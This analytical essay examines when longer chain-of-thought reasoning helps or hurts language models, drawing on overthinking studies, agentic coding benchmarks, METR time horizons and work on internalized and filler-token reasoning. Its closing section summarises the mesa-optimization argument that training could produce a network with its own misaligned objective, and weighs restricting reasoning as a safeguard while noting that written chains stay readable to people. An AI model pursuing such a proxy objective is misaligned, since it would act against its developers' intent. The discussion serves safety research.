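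The distractors did harm only when they looked usable. Snippets of Python code lowered Opus 4's accuracy to about 80%, while remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered the models' accuracy by no more than about 2 points. The numbers distracted OpenAI's models less, but questions resembling familiar puzzles misled them. One such question, modelled on the birthday paradox, gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. In the controlled set-up, o3 did better on these questions when they contained more distractors, presumably because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise.

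*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural set-up on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer on two of them and rose on the other two, one of which was MuSiQue. With distractors chosen to be especially misleading, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer on all four. As with R1's result, the extra length may not have caused the drop, since a distractor can both mislead a model and lengthen its reasoning.

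### Predicting a student's grade

In the second task, a model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using data such as hours of study, sleep and exercise. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. The true grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning budget and 5 with a long one, after reasoning that so much exercise must leave the student exhausted. Across 500 students, as it reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Study time is by far the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73.

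The dataset may be partly to blame. In several records that Gema and colleagues quote, the five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, so "physical activity" is probably just the time left over. Opus 4's reasoning mentioned the total but still treated the 9 hours as actual physical activity. Its inference would have been sensible if the label had been accurate.

Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with their grades lowered every model's error and removed the effect of reasoning length for all but o3-mini. The models looked for the most similar student among the examples and adjusted that student's grade. The loss of accuracy without examples therefore came mostly from missing information, since a model that can't check its theory against data can reason its way to a worse one.

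### Zebra puzzles

A zebra puzzle gives clues about the hobbies, sports, drinks and other attributes of people in a row. In one puzzle with eight people, the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing, who is immediately to the left of the Tennessee Titans supporter. The question is where the Titans supporter stands. The answer is position 8. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling in the largest grids takes at least 6,400 tokens, so these puzzles require long reasoning.

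In the natural set-up, longer answers were less accurate for every model. But when the researchers requested more reasoning, accuracy rose overall for the three Claude models and o3-mini. Gema and colleagues conclude that models allocate their own reasoning badly and that an explicit budget may make them more careful. The simpler explanation is that models wrote long answers because something had already gone wrong. The traces support this, since in the longest ones the model often tests one hypothesis after another to resolve a contradiction. However, o3-mini and o4-mini did get worse with more reasoning under the gentler prompt, which is some evidence against this explanation.

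*Know When to Stop* (2026) found a similar pattern in 960 solutions to AIME 2024 problems by a small Nemotron model. Among solutions of about the same length, the wrong ones contained more self-contradiction and more repeated calculation. Extra length is therefore partly a result of faulty reasoning that would have led to a wrong answer anyway.

### Benchmarks without a loss

Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three standard sets of arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K and MultiArith, and on a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added. They found no drop in accuracy with longer reasoning on any of these. This is only a weak test of long reasoning, because the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per problem even when told to use more.

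Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. On one task, which asks for an unusual ending to a famous phrase, Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped when it began to reason, then stayed level as the reasoning got longer.

Gema and colleagues built their own tasks because longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on existing ones. Results on the new tasks show that it can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

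### Correct answers that models abandon

Opus 4 had the right answer to the board-game question and then gave it up. To measure how often this happens, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split reasoning traces into steps at each line break. After every step, they inserted a sentence announcing that the model had just found the answer, which forced it to give one. They define harmful overthinking as giving the correct answer at some step but a wrong one at the end. The rate is

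$$H = A_{\text{any}} - A_{\text{end}}$$

where $A_{\text{any}}$ is the share of questions on which the model is right at one or more steps, including before any reasoning, and $A_{\text{end}}$ is its ordinary accuracy.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Right at any step | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
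| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 19 to 33 points in these tests, even though the models replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Half of Qwen3's wrong final answers on GPQA, and about 80% on AIME 2025, came after it had already reached a correct one.

These figures are upper limits on what better stopping could achieve, because stopping a trace at its first correct answer requires already knowing the answer. The measure also gives credit for switching between answers. Suppose a model gives all four options of every GPQA question at some step and then picks one at random. It would count as having been right on every question, with a harmful overthinking rate of 75%, even though it never knew any answers that earlier stopping could have preserved.

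Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, however. Among questions that models answered correctly at some step on benchmarks with images, 24% of free-form questions ended in a wrong answer, compared with 11% of multiple-choice questions. Guessing would produce the opposite pattern, since a guess is far less likely to be right without options. Another language model classified the errors in 4,842 of these traces, mostly as faulty logic or misread images. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark.

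Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 to reason for set numbers of tokens on 60 AIME problems. They report that accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. They also report that 79 answers changed from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and only 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers on 60 problems, which is inconsistent with the small drop in accuracy, so the late decline needs better evidence.

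### Stopping without knowing the answer

In practice, a rule for stopping early can't depend on knowing the correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping as soon as the model's answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. On the image benchmarks, stopping after five unchanged steps shortened the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two shortened it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. Later reasoning therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong.

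They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule. This rise is hard to reconcile with their definition of harmful overthinking. Cutting a trace short can't add a correct answer to it, so the sum of accuracy and harmful overthinking shouldn't increase, but it is 76.6% for full traces and 82.7% under the five-step rule. The fall in accuracy is safer to rely on than the rise in harmful overthinking.

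Models lose accuracy partly because they keep reasoning after they reach a correct answer. Stopping at the right point requires recognising that the answer is correct, which is itself a reasoning skill. A rule that stopped models from ever reconsidering an answer would also prevent the useful self-corrections that Nyandwi and colleagues found.

### Palindromes and substrings

*SyntaxBench* shows both an accuracy loss that depends on the prompt and a failure that ending the reasoning at a better point can't fix. It compares thinking on with thinking off and doesn't vary the length of reasoning. In one task, Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome.

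| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples, so the model can evidently check a palindrome in writing. With four examples, thinking lowered the share of palindromes the model recognised from 90.8% to 77.3%, while the model rejected nearly all other strings with or without thinking. The paper suggests that reasoning traces introduce variation in the form of the answer, but every answer was in a readable format. The examples, which presumably showed answers without reasoning, may also have led the model to check the strings less carefully, in which case the problem would be too little reasoning.

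In a harder task, the model must return the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. No model got more than 6.75% right when given four examples, with or without thinking. The procedure is simple (count characters until the first position, then copy), but the documents average more than 2,000 characters, and a single token often covers several characters. The models fail to carry out many steps accurately, and stopping the reasoning sooner would not help.

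### Models that choose how long to reason

Many 2026 models adjust how much they reason to suit each question, which should at least reduce wasted tokens. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that most thinking models wrote more than 1,300 tokens on simple questions, such as how many centimetres are in a one-metre rod. Switching thinking off is not a good solution, because the Qwen3 models scored 20% or less on the benchmark's harder questions without it.

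It is less clear whether adaptive length also prevents errors. Caldarella and colleagues compared DualMind-VLM, an image model trained to choose when to reason, with VL-Rethinker, one trained to reflect more. DualMind-VLM used about half as many steps and was almost equally accurate, at 66.3% and 66.6%. But it still abandoned a correct answer on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. Both are small research models, and there seem to be no published results for the adaptive modes of 2026's leading models on Gema and colleagues' tasks.

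Training that improves the reasoning itself may help more. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that when models answered questions about audio, accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning before training and fluctuated after ordinary reinforcement learning. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak only to 77.1%, but with much shorter traces. This suggests that on those questions the loss of accuracy came mainly from poor reasoning, which training could improve, and that the length penalty mostly saved tokens.

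In DeepSeek's tests, which were not designed to distract the model, V4.1-Flash lost no accuracy at higher effort settings. A strict limit on reasoning length would lower accuracy on ordinary tests. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and found several problems that its model solved reliably only after very long traces.

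## Software and long agentic tasks compared with mathematics

Thinking helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro far less with software and tool use than with contest mathematics. Switching it from Non-think to High mode raised its HMMT score by 62 points, but its scores on six tests of software and tool use by only 2 to 6 points. The expressivity account seems to predict that thinking will help as much with software as with mathematics, because fixing a bug in a large program also takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones.

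### How an agent fixes a bug

In these tests, the model works as an agent. It writes a command, a program called a scaffold or harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then writes its next command. For the coding tests in *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek gave the model one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and allowed up to 500 steps.

Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a file size of "1.5 MB". With thinking off, a session might go like this:

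| Step | What the model writes | What the computer returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search for the function that reads file sizes | The name of a file |
| 2 | A command to print the file | Code that accepts only whole numbers |
| 3 | An edit that allows decimals | Confirmation |
| 4 | A command to run the tests | One failure, because another function needs a whole number of bytes |
| 5 | An edit that rounds the result | Confirmation |
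| 6 | A command to run the tests again | No failures |

Each command $a_t$ depends on the task $q$ and on all the earlier commands and their results:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $o_i$ is the result of command $a_i$. The model wrote the commands and edits itself, so later forward passes can build on them, just as they can build on a chain of thought. A long session can contain thousands of tokens of serial work without any thinking.

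The results also give the model information that it would otherwise have to work out. At step 4, the tests showed how its edit affected the rest of the program, so it didn't have to predict the effect. An agent can run a program to see its output, whereas Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models had to predict the output by writing out the value of every variable, and they usually got it wrong.

With thinking turned off, a model can't compare several fixes before choosing one, but it can still try a fix, see what happens and try another. A Non-think agent therefore does much more than answer directly, which would mean writing a complete fix from the bug report alone.

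### V4-Pro's scores on agentic tasks

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual all consist of real software issues. Pro is harder than Verified, and Multilingual covers more programming languages. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks through a command line. MCPAtlas and Toolathlon test whether an agent can use a wide range of tools and online services. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

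| Test | Non-think | High | Max | Gain, Non-think to High | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 5.8 points | 22% |
| MCPAtlas | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 4.8 points | 16% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 4.3 points | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 4.2 points | 10% |
| Toolathlon | 46.3% | 49.0% | 51.8% | 2.7 points | 5% |
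| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 2.3 points | 5% |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 62.3 points | 91% |

The gains are small but probably real. V4-Flash also improved on all six agentic tests, by 0.5 to 7.5 points, and twelve gains out of twelve are unlikely to be due to chance.

V4-Pro solves about 7% fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks in Non-think mode than in High mode, but 66% fewer HMMT problems. The difference between code and mathematics can't explain this gap, because reasoning also raised V4-Pro's score on contest programming by 33 points. Contest problems differ from SWE-bench Verified tasks in that the model submits one program without running it first.

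Max mode accounts for a larger share of the gain from reasoning on agentic tasks than on contest problems. V4-Pro's average score on the six agentic tests rose 4.0 points from Non-think to High and another 1.9 from High to Max. On Terminal-Bench, the second gain was slightly larger than the first. On HMMT, almost all of the gain came between Non-think and High.

### More effort in longer sessions

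DeepSeek tested a later model at several effort settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's score by 8.2 points on both DeepSWE, a newer set of software engineering tasks (from 66.0% to 74.2%), and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 82.4% to 90.6%). The average gain on the eight tests of reasoning and knowledge was 9.2 points, but only about 4.8 excluding Apex.

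With V4.1-Flash, longer thinking helped software agents at least as much as on most reasoning tests. This is consistent with V4-Pro's results, because effort 25 already involves considerable thinking. The large difference between mathematics and software appears in the first stretch of thinking and mostly disappears after that.

According to DeepSeek, the effort setting also controls how much an agent explores and checks across the whole session. An agent at high effort may read more files and run more tests, so some of the 8 points may come from extra feedback rather than extra reasoning. Scores and total output per session aren't enough to separate the two.

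More effort did not always improve scores. DeepSeek's appendix, which covers three scaffolds, reports plateaus and dips at intermediate settings in most comparisons, although the main text describes accuracy on software tasks as rising steadily with effort. The final increase to effort 100 made sessions 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improved scores only marginally. The scaffold mattered about as much as the effort setting. With effort fixed at 100, DeepSWE scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% across eight scaffold configurations. Agentic scores from different laboratories can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the model.

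### Searching when feedback is poor

Thinking can help an agent much more when its tools give no feedback on whether its approach is working. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) tests agents on finding information across 100 websites with 18.4 million documents. In the hardest version, the searching agent can't read the sites itself. It has at most 15 turns to choose sites, send requests to the separate agent that manages each one, and use the replies.

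The table shows how turning on thinking in DeepSeek-V3.2 affects scores on 354 web searches. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the relevant document appears near the top of the first three results.

| How the system searches | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| One central index of all the sites | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| A program picks sites whose text resembles the query | 33.0 | 34.0 |
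| The model picks the sites | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| The model picks sites and questions their agents | 12.3 | 33.4 |

Thinking added 15 and 21 points when the model had to choose sites, but made almost no difference when it didn't. Without thinking, the model's choices led to much worse results than a simple comparison of texts did. With thinking, the results were about as good. Better choices may not account for the whole gain, because thinking also reduced the number of malformed requests in two Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 may have lost points to malformed requests too.

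Thinking also raised accuracy on short questions from 17.0% to 30.2% in the hardest version. But the test has only 53 of these questions, so correct answers rose from 9 to 16, and chance could explain much of that. On long research reports, the share of key points covered rose from 58.1% to 65.0%.

The contrast with software fits the idea that feedback can replace planning. An agent can learn from a failed test that its fix is wrong, and often where the error is. When a website returns mediocre documents, the agent can't tell from them whether another site has better ones. It also can't try every site in only 15 turns, so its first choices matter more.

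BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, shows a similar pattern. V4-Flash rose from 53.5% in High mode to 73.2% in Max, by far its largest gain between those modes on any agentic test. V4-Pro rose only from 80.4% to 83.4%. DeepSeek gives no Non-think scores for BrowseComp, so the full effect of thinking is unknown. Still, these results show that "agentic" is too broad a category for predicting how much thinking will help.

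### What training adds to both modes

Comparing modes of one model misses whatever reasoning training adds to its weights, because that improves the score with thinking off as well.

This effect may be large in software. With thinking off, V4-Pro scored 24 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than R1, which always reasons. That gap is four times as large as the gain V4-Pro gets from thinking. V4-Pro learned to imitate specialist models, including some for coding and agentic work, and its Non-think mode can benefit from what they learned.

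Reasoning training can't explain all of the improvement, because V4-Pro is also much larger than R1 and was trained on more data, and the companies' scaffolds have changed. But the same pattern appears over a shorter period. On DeepSWE, V4-Flash scored 54.4% and an updated V4-Pro scored 62.7%, both in Max mode. V4.1-Flash scored 66.0% at effort 25. DeepSeek says the only substantial change to its post-training between these models was the data, which included many automatically generated agentic tasks. V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture and almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, so the new data may not explain the whole gain.

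Training on agentic tasks probably explains more of this progress than training on written reasoning. R1 had a lot of training on written reasoning but little on agentic tasks, and its gain on software was small. The effects are hard to separate in later models because developers now train models to reason and use tools in the same sessions.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length means the time a human expert takes, and a model may be much faster or slower. The researchers timed people on three sets of tasks, most of them in software, and then ran models on the same tasks.

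According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the task's length. In one form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new measurements, gives the 80% horizon as well.

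In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reported horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series no longer measures precisely how fast the best models are improving.

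These figures compare successive models rather than the same model with thinking on and off, so they can only show whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

### Separate trends for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: METR's 50% horizon, Epoch's own Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a coding test. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This penalises curves that fit the past closely but predict badly.

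On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. For METR's horizon, the lines were fitted to the logarithm. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single line fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, best.

Epoch AI points out that when developers introduced reasoning tokens, they also began to use much more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Several curves without a split between model types fitted almost as well, so the data aren't enough to identify a single cause. METR also slightly modified its scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, the first reasoning models in the series, which further complicates its measurements.

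The age of the models also affects the comparison. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best Capabilities Index score had risen by 14 points per year since September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. But its list of record-setting non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Their record rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the first year, with Claude 3 Opus, and then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. In that second year, non-reasoning models were therefore improving almost as quickly as reasoning models, perhaps because their developers were using similar data and training methods.

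Comparing two models released at almost the same time avoids the problem of age. In July 2025, Alibaba released a thinking version and an ordinary version of its largest Qwen3 model. They score 144.8 and 139.0 respectively in Epoch's table, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. At 14 points per year, the difference of almost 6 points equals about five months of progress. The difference still combines the effects of thinking and of different training, and the scores are averages over many benchmarks, so they don't measure software performance separately.

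Progress on WeirdML did not appear to speed up when reasoning models arrived, even though the test provides little feedback, allowing only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. This is some evidence that scarce feedback isn't enough to make reasoning valuable and that training also matters. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too short to detect a change.

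### What limits the gain on software

The comparison between contest programming and repository bugs suggests that feedback from running code is the main reason thinking adds so little on repository bugs. An experiment could test this by giving one model the same bugs with thinking on and off, and with and without permission to run code. If feedback is the reason, thinking should help more when the model can't run code.

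Success may also depend mostly on knowledge, which thinking can't supply. The agent gets some of this knowledge by reading files in the repository, and the rest has to come from the model's weights. Knowledge in the weights doesn't seem to be the main limit on SWE-bench Verified, where V4-Flash scored 73.7% in Non-think mode and the much larger V4-Pro scored 73.6%. If that knowledge were the main limit, larger models should do much better, as they did on SimpleQA Verified.

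Knowledge seems to matter more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where V4-Pro scored 59.1% in Non-think mode and V4-Flash scored 56.9% in Max mode. It may matter still more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks. With both models at their highest effort setting, V4.1-Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by 90.6% to 89.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but scored 31.2% on version 4.0 compared with 51.8% for Opus. DeepSeek attributes the gap to expert knowledge that its smaller model lacks.

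Flawed tests can also make gains look smaller. In the February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified reported by The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and switching V4-Pro to High mode would have removed 58% of the avoidable errors, compared with 22% of all errors.

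A model can exceed this ceiling by passing flawed tests through luck or by remembering the original fixes, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. But the ceiling fits DeepSeek's comparison, where V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all scored between 80.2% and 80.8%. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking helps with software in general. Flawed tests are a less convincing explanation for the small gain on Toolathlon, where V4-Pro gained less than 3 points from a score of 46.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.6%, so V4-Pro had room to improve.

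Software work may also contain fewer dependent steps than the length of a session suggests. In a preliminary experiment with V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek let one agent hand parts of a task to teammates, which worked at the same time. The tasks came from ProgramBench, where models rebuild whole programs. After eight hours, 30.0% of the team's attempts passed at least 95% of the tests, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. Agents can therefore do some of the work in parallel, which isn't possible when each step needs the result of the one before. The team presumably used more computation in total, so the experiment doesn't show that teamwork is more efficient.

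### Small improvements over many steps

The calculation for Tower of Hanoi applies to agents too. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes

$$0.99^{100} = 37\%$$

of such tasks. At 99.5% per step, it completes

$$0.995^{100} = 61\%$$

so an improvement of half a percentage point per step adds 24 points. It also doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

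This makes V4-Pro's small gains more puzzling, because thinking has many chances to help in a long session. But a mistake doesn't usually ruin a software task if the agent can find and correct it. In the hypothetical case in the next table, thinking cuts the chance of a mistake per step from 1% to 0.5%, and tests reveal some of the mistakes in time for the agent to fix them.

| Mistakes that the agent catches and fixes | Tasks completed without thinking | With thinking | Gain |
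|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| Half | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Thinking prevents the same number of mistakes in each row, but when the agent catches 90% of its mistakes, the gain shrinks to about the size of V4-Pro's gains. With good feedback, thinking could therefore look almost useless on a benchmark even if it halves the number of mistakes.

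The calculation can also run backwards, from V4-Pro's scores to its steps. If a task succeeds only when every step avoids an uncorrected mistake, and these mistakes are independent, the share of them that thinking prevents is

$$1 - \frac{\ln A_r}{\ln A_d}$$

to a close approximation, whatever the number of steps. For SWE-bench Verified in High mode, it comes to about 25%. For HMMT, it is 95%. So the difference between software and mathematics isn't just an effect of how errors add up over different numbers of steps.

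If thinking prevents 25% of uncorrected mistakes, the agent can complete tasks about a third longer at the same success rate. That equals five or six weeks of progress, based on METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 89 days. On tasks five times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro would score 22% without thinking and 32% with it, a gain of 10 points, compared with 6 on SWE-bench Verified itself. The gain would be near its maximum at that length and would shrink on longer tasks, as it did on the longest planning puzzles.

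These estimates are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent that misunderstands a bug report may make the same mistake at every step. Long projects may also have fewer reliable tests than benchmark bugs, which come with tests. If so, agents would catch fewer of their mistakes on long projects, and thinking would help more than the SWE-bench scores suggest.

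## What could replace written reasoning and what denying deliberation would cost

A coding agent with thinking turned off can make up for much of the loss by running commands and reading test results. Other tasks may also have substitutes, so a model might lose less under a lasting restriction on written reasoning than it now gains from that reasoning. The main argument for such restrictions concerns what neural networks might learn to do internally.

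### Why training might produce search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, starts from the fact that training is an optimization process that searches for a network that scores well. The resulting network might also run an optimization process, comparing plans or actions by how well they serve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate skilfully to something red instead of a door.

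Some tasks reward search more than others. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but no list of rules covers every chess position. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the environment has $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search in each situation uses up $f(x)$ bits of training. The total for each situation is then

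$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose each bit of search ability uses 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, each loses 5 bits of tuning and gains only 1 bit from search, so fixed rules are better. With 1,000 kinds, each loses only 0.05 bits and still gains 1, so search is better.

Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a general procedure for solving any maze can be simpler than a list of the turns in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues offered no experiments to test these theoretical arguments.

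### Design choices that might discourage it

One option is to penalise the network for computation time. The network would then have to learn useful rules of thumb during training instead of searching when it meets a new situation. But Hubinger and colleagues call this penalty a "double-edged sword" because, if a mesa-optimizer did arise, the penalty would favour one with an objective that is quick to evaluate, even if it only roughly matched the intended objective. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out how stubbing a toe affects that goal.

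Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to search. Their argument implies that restricting memory would make mesa-optimizers less likely, though they don't explicitly propose it. They had in mind recurrent networks, which pass internal states from one step to the next. A chain of thought serves a similar purpose, except that people can read what the model has stored.

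Developers could also supply the search themselves. In a chess program, they could write the tree search and train the network only to evaluate positions, so the network would have less need to learn its own search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything, since varied tasks make search worthwhile.

### The cost of denial

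The cost of denying deliberation on a task is the accuracy that a model loses after it has used the best substitute still permitted:

$$C = A_r - \max_{s \in S} A_s$$

Here $A_r$ is accuracy with reasoning, $S$ is the set of permitted substitutes and $A_s$ is accuracy with substitute $s$. If $S$ includes answering directly, the accuracy lost by denying reasoning can't be larger than the gain from reasoning over answering directly. The loss is negative when the model does better without reasoning.

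The cost depends on what a restriction forbids, and there are three degrees of denial:

- A ban on written steps forces the model to answer directly but leaves it free to compute whatever it can within its layers.
- A cap on written steps allows a short chain of thought. As V4.1-Flash's effort settings showed, the same cap can be very costly on one task (Apex) and almost free on another (GPQA Diamond).
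- Limits on computation inside the network include time penalties, fewer layers and restrictions on memory. The proposals from Hubinger and colleagues are of this kind.

Nearly all the evidence on reasoning concerns the first two. The closest evidence on limits inside the network comes from He and colleagues' small transformers, which could track far more permutations in one pass with eight layers than with four.

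### Internalized chains

A model may be able to learn to do in its layers the reasoning it used to write out. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write out every step. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model wrote the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then removed tokens from the beginning of the written steps, a few at a time, and continued training after each removal until the model had to go straight from the question to the answer.

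The table compares this with ordinary training on full chains and with ordinary training on answers alone. The difference between the written and internalized scores is the performance lost when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

| Task and model | Direct | Internalized | Written | Gain from writing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
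| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 28 points | 11 points |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 27 points | 9 points |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 46 points | 43 points |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 30 points | 17 points |

The multiplication result shows that a direct score can understate what a model is able to compute. GPT-2 Small, with only 117 million parameters, scored 0% after training on answers alone, even though its layers could do the whole calculation. This is consistent with the expressivity theorems, since multiplication is in TC0. With 11-digit numbers, the model couldn't internalize the whole chain, but when it still wrote out some of the steps, it scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as with the full chain.

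Word problems were harder to internalize, although their chains were much shorter (about 20 tokens, compared with 246 for 9-digit multiplication). Multiplication always follows the same procedure, and the model had 808,000 examples, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of operations. Internalization gave Phi-3 only 3 of the 46 points it gained from written reasoning. In a later comparison, *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) lists LLaMA 3.1 8B at 50% on GSM8K with an internalized chain and 77% with a written one. Internalization therefore seems most promising for long, repetitive calculations and much less promising for problems that each need a new plan.

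### Pause and filler tokens

Extra tokens before the answer, even meaningless ones, give a model more positions to compute in. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a special pause token at random places in the training text of a 1-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned and tested the model with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. It did better than an ordinary model on eight of nine tasks. The improvement was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but only 1 point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers added pauses only during fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and the GSM8K score fell.

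This is almost the reverse of the pattern for written steps, which help a lot with arithmetic and very little with commonsense questions. The model may have been too weak at mathematics to benefit, but the theory also predicts this difference, because pauses add parallel computation while a chain of thought adds serial computation.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a task that parallel computation should help with. The model gets a list of digit pairs and has to decide whether any three add up to 00 when each column is added separately and the tens are dropped, as 10, 73 and 27 do. A four-layer transformer learned to solve the task perfectly when it wrote a row of dots before answering, but failed without them. The model can use each dot to add one pair of entries, and a later layer can check all the sums against the remaining entries at once. Pfau and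 colleagues point out that a transformer with filler is still confined to TC0, so dots can't replace a chain of thought on inherently serial problems.

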